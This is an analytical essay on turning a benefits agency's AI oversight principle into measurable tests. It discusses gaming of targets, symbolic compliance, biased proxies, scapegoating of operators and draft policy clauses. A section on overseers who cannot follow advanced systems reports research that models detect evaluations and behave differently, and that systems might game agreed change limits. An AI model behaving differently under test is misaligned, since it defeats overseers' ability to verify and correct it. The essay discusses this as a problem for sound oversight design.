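The benefits agency could avoid its own requirement the way employers did. Every clause depends on the word "flag", so if the supplier's next version ranked claims from most to least suspicious and staff worked down the list, the agency could argue that its AI no longer flagged anyone. The drafter therefore needs to define a flag by what happens to the claimant.

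The drafter also wants to know whether the AI flags some groups more often than others. The impact ratio can help, but a flag is a bad outcome, so it matters whether the ratio compares the claims that are flagged or those that aren't. Suppose the AI flags 2% of foreign nationals' claims and 1% of citizens' claims. The shares not flagged are 98% and 99%, which gives a reassuring ratio of 0.99, but foreign nationals' claims are flagged at twice the rate of citizens' claims.

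> A claim counts as flagged if software scores, ranks or flags it and staff then consider stopping the payment, whatever weight they give the software's result. Each quarter, the agency must publish the share of claims flagged for each sex and each nationality, using only its own claims. It must count claimants whose sex or nationality it does not know in whichever way makes the gap between groups largest, and publish how many there are. If a group has fewer than 5,000 claims in a quarter, the agency must combine quarters until the group has at least 5,000. If one group's share is more than 1.25 times another's, the Head of Claims Review must publish the reason within 15 days and correct any fault in the AI that contributed to the gap. The agency must keep all earlier results on its website.

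The limit of 1.25 is the inverse of the four-fifths rule (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). The agency must explain exceeding it, but doing so does not count as a breach, because one group may really have more claims that need checking. If the agency gives this reason, the ombudsman can use the quarterly sample to check whether that group's flags are wrong more often.

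## What is lost in turning a principle into a test

The benefits agency's policy on AI used to be one line about "appropriate human oversight". It now fills several pages and includes many numbers. For example, staff must reject 80% of wrong flags, and the gap between groups has a limit of 1.25. Checkers can apply the new text, but it leaves out things the old line covered. A reviewer who insults claimants on the phone is hardly providing appropriate oversight, but the new clauses don't forbid it.

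For decades, economists, sociologists and lawyers have objected to turning principles into tests. Some of their objections apply to any test, but most apply only to badly designed ones.

### Measures that become targets

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Around the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes, and added that using a measure for control also damages the work being measured. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much schoolchildren's test scores improved. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the test.

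The agency's standard could lead to something similar. Suppose 40 of each month's 50 wrong flags come from misread payslips, which are easy to spot, and the other 10 concern disabled claimants with complicated medical evidence. Staff who checked every payslip but no medical files would catch 80% of the wrong flags, enough to meet the standard, while 10 disabled people a month would wrongly lose their benefits.

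Adding a second measure with different weaknesses helps. If about nine of each reviewer's 46 planted flags concerned medical evidence, a reviewer who ignored that evidence would fail the quarterly test.

Targets can do some good even when people cheat. English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and from 2001 their public ratings depended partly on meeting this target. Reported response times improved, but Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood wrote in 2006 that about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes.

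Goodhart's objection applies to every test with consequences, because people always have some reason to focus on whatever the test counts. A drafter can only limit the damage. But having no target may be worse, since the agency's staff caught no wrong flags without one.

### Forms without effects

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how US employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. According to a summary of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. Many set up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, but often gave the offices no real authority. Edelman (2016) calls this "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation adopts the structures a law seems to require without achieving the intended effect.

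Courts then began to accept the forms as evidence. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues) examined federal discrimination cases from the first 35 years after the Act. Judges increasingly inferred from an employer's procedures that it had not discriminated, without examining whether the procedures worked. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same cases and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges did this. The correlation was strongest in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It does not prove that deference decided these cases, because some judges may have mentioned a procedure only to support a decision they had already reached. But a court could easily look at the benefits agency's training records and "reject" button and conclude that its oversight must be adequate.

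This history counts against vague laws at least as much as against tests. Employers could choose the forms of compliance because nobody had specified what effect they should have. Krieger and colleagues also cite research showing that structures worked when they had concrete goals for which the employer had to answer. Agreements that set federal contractors goals and timetables for hiring and promoting women and minorities raised the numbers of both in management, while diversity training did little. *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders* tracked more than 800 firms over three decades and found that policies on paper often had adverse effects, but recruitment and mentoring programmes led by managers were highly effective.

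Edelman's objection is therefore strong against document checks but weak against checks of behaviour. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power raised a problem that affects both kinds of check. He argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's own controls instead of its work, and that organisations reshape themselves to be easy to audit. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he describes a later model in which the audit trail itself helps form the organisation.

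Reviewers at the agency must record a reason for every decision. "Payslip misread" takes two words, but explaining a doubt about whether a claimant understood a question takes a paragraph. Reviewers might gradually stop acting on doubts that are hard to write down. Every behaviour check needs records, so any test will cause some of this loss.

### Rules that catch too much and too little

The Head of Claims Review has ten days to decide whether a suspension was wrongful. This deadline is too strict when a hospital takes twelve days to send a claimant's records, because the agency has to resume payments even if it has done everything it could. The deadline is too lenient when a claimant faces eviction in three days. "As quickly as the circumstances require" would suit both cases, but two checkers might disagree about whether the Head had complied.

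Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gives the classic economic analysis of this choice. In his terms, lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards. A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to work out the answers in advance. A standard costs more to use, because people must pay for advice on what it might mean and judges must work out the answer in each case. A rule is therefore cheaper overall when:

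> extra cost of writing the rule < number of cases × saving per case

Suppose writing a precise definition of a wrongful suspension takes 600 hours and cuts the work on each dispute from 25 hours to 5. The time saved would equal the time spent writing it after 30 disputes (600 ÷ 20), which the agency could easily reach in a month. For a kind of failure that happens once in ten years, a rule that took the same effort and saved the same time per case would need 300 years to reach that point. This supports the agency's mix of fixed rules for individual suspensions and structured discretion over the remedy when staff miss their quarterly standard.

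Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can be as subtle as a standard, though people often compare crude rules with subtle standards. The agency's deadline could be ten days normally, two days for a claimant facing eviction, and longer while a hospital holds the records. These exceptions would deal with both awkward cases, but each one makes the rule harder to write and to follow.

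Standards have another advantage when nobody yet knows what compliance costs. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that watches what companies do, infers their costs, and then sets a more suitable requirement. Companies that guessed the requirement wrong have to pay to adjust. But a large company can choose its behaviour to influence the final standard, which it cannot do once a rule is fixed. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, so a regulator that waited to see how much oversight they considered reasonable would give each of them a reason to provide little.

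This objection applies to precise rules for faults that are rare or vary widely. For a fault that occurs 50 times a month, a vague standard probably costs more than a precise rule and protects claimants less.

### Passing the test with the wrong aim

The US healthcare algorithm that used patients' expected costs to measure their needs did well on the usual tests. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, reports that it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median risk score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for white patients $4,995. The algorithm didn't use race as an input. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated this algorithm and nine other leading ones of its kind by how accurately they predicted cost.

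The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health. Among patients who scored just high enough to be automatically selected for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of conditions.

To estimate how many Black patients were missing out, the researchers ran a simulation. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. People sometimes cite this as the effect of replacing cost with a better measure, but it is the effect of completely closing the gap in health at the cut-off. The researchers tested better measures separately, by training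 three new models on the same kind of data:

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% by risk | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

When the model predicted illness instead of total cost, the share of Black patients among those it selected nearly doubled, and the model became only somewhat worse at finding high-cost patients. The choice of what to predict therefore affected the racial makeup of the selected group far more than the usual measure of accuracy.

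Human oversight did not fix the problem. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, and 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, compared with 18.3% if the programme had picked at random from patients with similar scores.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, use this case to argue that audits usually start too late, after an institution has already chosen the system's aim. They warn of "bias laundering", in which a political choice becomes a technical target, passes an audit and returns to the public with the audit's authority. Their "power test" would add four questions to existing assessments and procurement reviews:

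- Who defined the problem, which alternatives did they consider, and what stands in for the real goal?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contract, and can the institution leave its supplier?
- Who receives the benefits, and who bears the errors and the cost of appealing?
- Who can contest a decision and get it corrected in time?

The agency's requirement already covers much of the last question and some of the second, but it handles the first badly. Its AI looks for people who may be overpaid, and nobody has explained why it does not also look for people who are underpaid. The agency could meet every threshold for years without finding any underpaid claimants.

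Measurement also exposed the healthcare algorithm's bias. When its manufacturer tried predicting a combination of health and cost, one measure of the bias fell by 84%. The objection therefore applies to tests that take a system's aim for granted. The power test can only partly correct this, because its questions have no pass mark. Two checkers could agree on whether an audit report names the people who chose the aim, but may well disagree about whether the aim is legitimate.

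### Overseers who take the blame

Naming a person makes it easier to find who must correct a fault, but also easier to find a scapegoat. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the scapegoat to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it.

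Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had put up with a recurring blockage in the pipes for weeks and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but wrote that the accident would have been minor without "human failures".

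Elish sees the same risk for the people who supervise self-driving cars. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, MIT Technology Review reported that the press first blamed the company but within days turned to the distracted safety driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some blame, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

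The usual reply is to match people's responsibility to their power, as the agency has done for the Head of Claims Review. This answers most of the objection, which is mainly about people who are responsible for things they can't control.

Precise evidence can still create a crumple zone. The agency's log records when each reviewer opened a file, when they decided and why. It does not record the supplier's decision to leave a claimant's employment history off the screen, or the finance director's decision not to replace a reviewer who left. After a scandal, investigators would find far more evidence about the reviewer than about anyone else. An investigation should therefore have to establish what the reviewer could see, how much time they had, and who decided both.

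### Who settles the values

Setting a threshold, such as the agency's tolerance of ten wrongful suspensions a month, requires value judgements. In the EU, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC make many of these judgements. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, assesses six ways of governing AI against requirements from political theory. Rost considers the Act the most democratically authorised of the six but still rates its legitimacy as "strained", partly because the standards bodies turn words such as "fairness" and "human oversight" into specifications without the democratic authority of the legislation. Rost calls this "regulatory opacity", because the meaning can change between the law and the standard without the public noticing.

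The best reply to this objection is that somebody always settles these values. Under the agency's old policy, each reviewer decided how much doubt justified stopping someone's income, and nobody wrote the answers down. Claimants can at least challenge a published limit of ten wrongful suspensions a month. The objection therefore applies mostly to numbers set in private.

Requiring a number also makes it harder to agree on a law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that people who disagree deeply can often settle a question by leaving part of it open. Legislators who could never agree whether to tolerate 10 wrongful suspensions a month or 50 may all vote for "appropriate" oversight. If the law had to contain the number, it might not pass. Legislators usually leave the number to somebody else, which is how standards bodies came to have so much influence.

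### Systems that overseers cannot follow

A test assumes that the tester can recognise a failure. Rost's main concern is that this assumption weakens as AI becomes more capable than the people overseeing it. The six cases range from sentencing software in US courts to the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies. Rost rates each from "strong" to "failing" on six dimensions:

- legitimacy: whether those bound by decisions receive reasons they could accept;
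- accountability, in Bovens's sense;
- corrigibility: whether outsiders can correct or stop the AI;
- non-domination: whether affected people can effectively challenge decisions;
- subsidiarity: whether decisions happen at the lowest level that works;
- institutional resilience: whether the arrangement survives the failure of one part.

Of the 36 ratings, 19 are "strained" or "failing". These include all six ratings for the companies' voluntary commitments, but only one for the US regulator of AI medical devices.

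Rost also distinguishes six reasons why overseers may be unable to see what they need:

| Reason | Rost's example | Does disclosure solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| A company keeps information secret | Sentencing software | Yes |
| There is too much to review | More than 1,250 authorised AI medical devices | Partly |
| Standards bodies redefine the law's terms | EU AI Act | Partly |
| Nobody can measure the thing directly | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | No |
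| The AI detects tests and behaves differently | UK AI Security Institute | No |
| The company writes, runs and judges its own tests | Voluntary commitments | No |

The fourth row covers what inspectors can measure. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges and measure uranium, but a test can show only that an AI has a capability, not that it lacks one. The fifth row covers a harder problem. Rost cites research in which leading models recognised evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy, and argues that even full access to such a model may not reveal how it will behave in use.

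Rost suggests that legitimacy and non-domination weaken most as AI becomes more capable, because both require people to understand what a system is doing. Corrigibility and resilience appear to depend more on how well people design the institutions. For example, a regulator can order a company to switch off an AI without understanding how the AI works.

The ratings only weakly support this pattern. Legitimacy is strained or failing in four of the six cases and non-domination in five, compared with three each for corrigibility and resilience. One person made all the ratings, and the difference could disappear if a second rater disagreed on one or two of them. The most capable AI in the sample is also subject to the weakest institutions, and Rost accepts that six cases are too few to separate the effect of capability from that of weak institutions. The ratings also predate the White House Accord.

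The objection applies strongly to any test that relies on an AI behaving the same way during the test as in use. The benefits agency uses one such test. It doesn't retest its reviewers if a new version of the AI gives nearly the same results on a fixed set of 1,000 past claims. This resembles a US arrangement for medical devices, in which the manufacturer and the regulator agree in advance which changes need no new review. Rost considers that arrangement the most transferable idea in the sample, but expects it to stop working once a system can game the agreed limits. Even if the AI can't game the agency's test, the supplier could tune a new version until the results on those 1,000 claims stayed the same. Drawing new claims for each comparison would prevent that.

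An AI's sophistication is much less of a problem for tests of outcomes. A caseworker can use a tenancy agreement and a bank statement to establish whether a claimant was entitled to housing benefit, however sophisticated the AI that flagged the claim. But such tests work only where people can check the outcome and reverse a mistake, so they are of little use against an AI that behaves well until it causes a disaster.

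Going back to a vague principle would not help either, because an overseer who can't tell whether an advanced AI has passed a precise test is no better able to judge whether oversight of that AI is "appropriate". The objection therefore applies to human oversight in general. For the most capable systems, it is a reason to limit what the AI can do as well as test it.

### Designs that limit the losses

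A purpose clause briefly states, above the test, what the test is for. It limits the damage from gaming and from gaps in the rules. UK tax law has had something similar since 2013. Its general anti-abuse rule lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement that follows the detailed rules but that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

It also brings back the vagueness the drafter has worked to remove. If the agency could be penalised for breaching the purpose, nobody would know in advance what counted as a breach. The drafter can avoid this by attaching penalties only to missed thresholds and requiring a review of the thresholds when there is evidence that the purpose is not being met.

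Scheduled revision deals with tests that have gone out of date. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, notes that a system can keep its approval and its place on the risk register while its role changes unnoticed. A tool approved for summarising documents may end up ranking them, or advice may become the decision because staff always follow it. Erpenbach recommends a periodic "functional continuity review" to check whether the system still does what somebody approved. He also recommends treating significant updates and new uses as possible reasons to reopen the approval. At the agency, managers might start using flags to decide whose home to visit, and none of the current clauses would apply because no payment would stop.

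Revising the measures also makes it hard to compare one year with the next, and every review gives the agency a chance to argue for an easier target. Using the old and new measures together for a year would help with both problems.

Outcome checks measure what happens to people, ideally using a figure that nobody is rewarded for improving. The agency could interview a random sample of people whose payments stopped, including those who never appealed. If staff only just met both parts of the quarterly standard, they would reject about 87 of each month's 1,000 flags, leaving about 913 suspensions, 10 of them wrongful. That is 1.1%, or about three people in a sample of 300. Ten or more would turn up by chance less than 1% of the time, so finding that many would strongly suggest that the test was missing something.

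The last design is a right to contest the test itself. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to have a say in a system's objectives before anyone uses it, and a way to report harm afterwards. EU law gives this kind of right to governments rather than individuals. Under a 2012 regulation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a technical standard does not fully satisfy the law it is meant to support. People also need to be able to read a test to challenge it, and standards bodies usually charge for their documents. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned the Commission's refusal to release four standards, mostly on toy safety, to two non-profits.

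A right to contest can become a way to delay. An agency that disliked a limit could challenge it repeatedly and ignore it in the meantime, so existing limits should stay in force until somebody with authority changes them. The drafter puts these designs together in a final clause:

> The purpose of this policy is that nobody loses a benefit they are entitled to because of a flag, and that the agency treats people with respect while it checks their claims. Nobody may be penalised solely for failing to meet this purpose. Each year, the ombudsman's staff must interview 300 people drawn at random from everyone whose payments stopped after a flag, and decide whether each was entitled to the money. The minister must review every limit in this policy within three months if at least ten of the 300 were entitled to the money, if the agency starts using flags for anything new, or if two years have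 passed since the last review. In each review, the minister must consider whether the software has the right aim, and must hear from claimants. Any claimant, claimants' organisation, member of staff or supplier may ask the ombudsman to find that a limit defeats the purpose. The ombudsman must publish a decision within 60 days. If the ombudsman agrees, the minister must change the limit within 30 days or publish the reasons for keeping it. All limits stay in force until the minister changes them. Any investigation of a reviewer's mistake must establish what information and how much time the reviewer had, and who decided this. The 1,000 past claims used to check a new version of the AI must be drawn at random each time, and the supplier may not see them beforehand.

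The new duties of the minister and the ombudsman need a statute, like the earlier ones. The interviews would take perhaps 300 hours a year.

Suppose the agency meets all its limits, but most of the ten wrongful suspensions it is allowed each month affect homeless people, who often don't receive its letters. The interviews would probably reveal about three wrongful suspensions, too few to trigger a review. A homelessness charity could still ask the ombudsman to find that the limit defeats the purpose, and the minister would have to lower it or explain in public why those people should keep losing their money.
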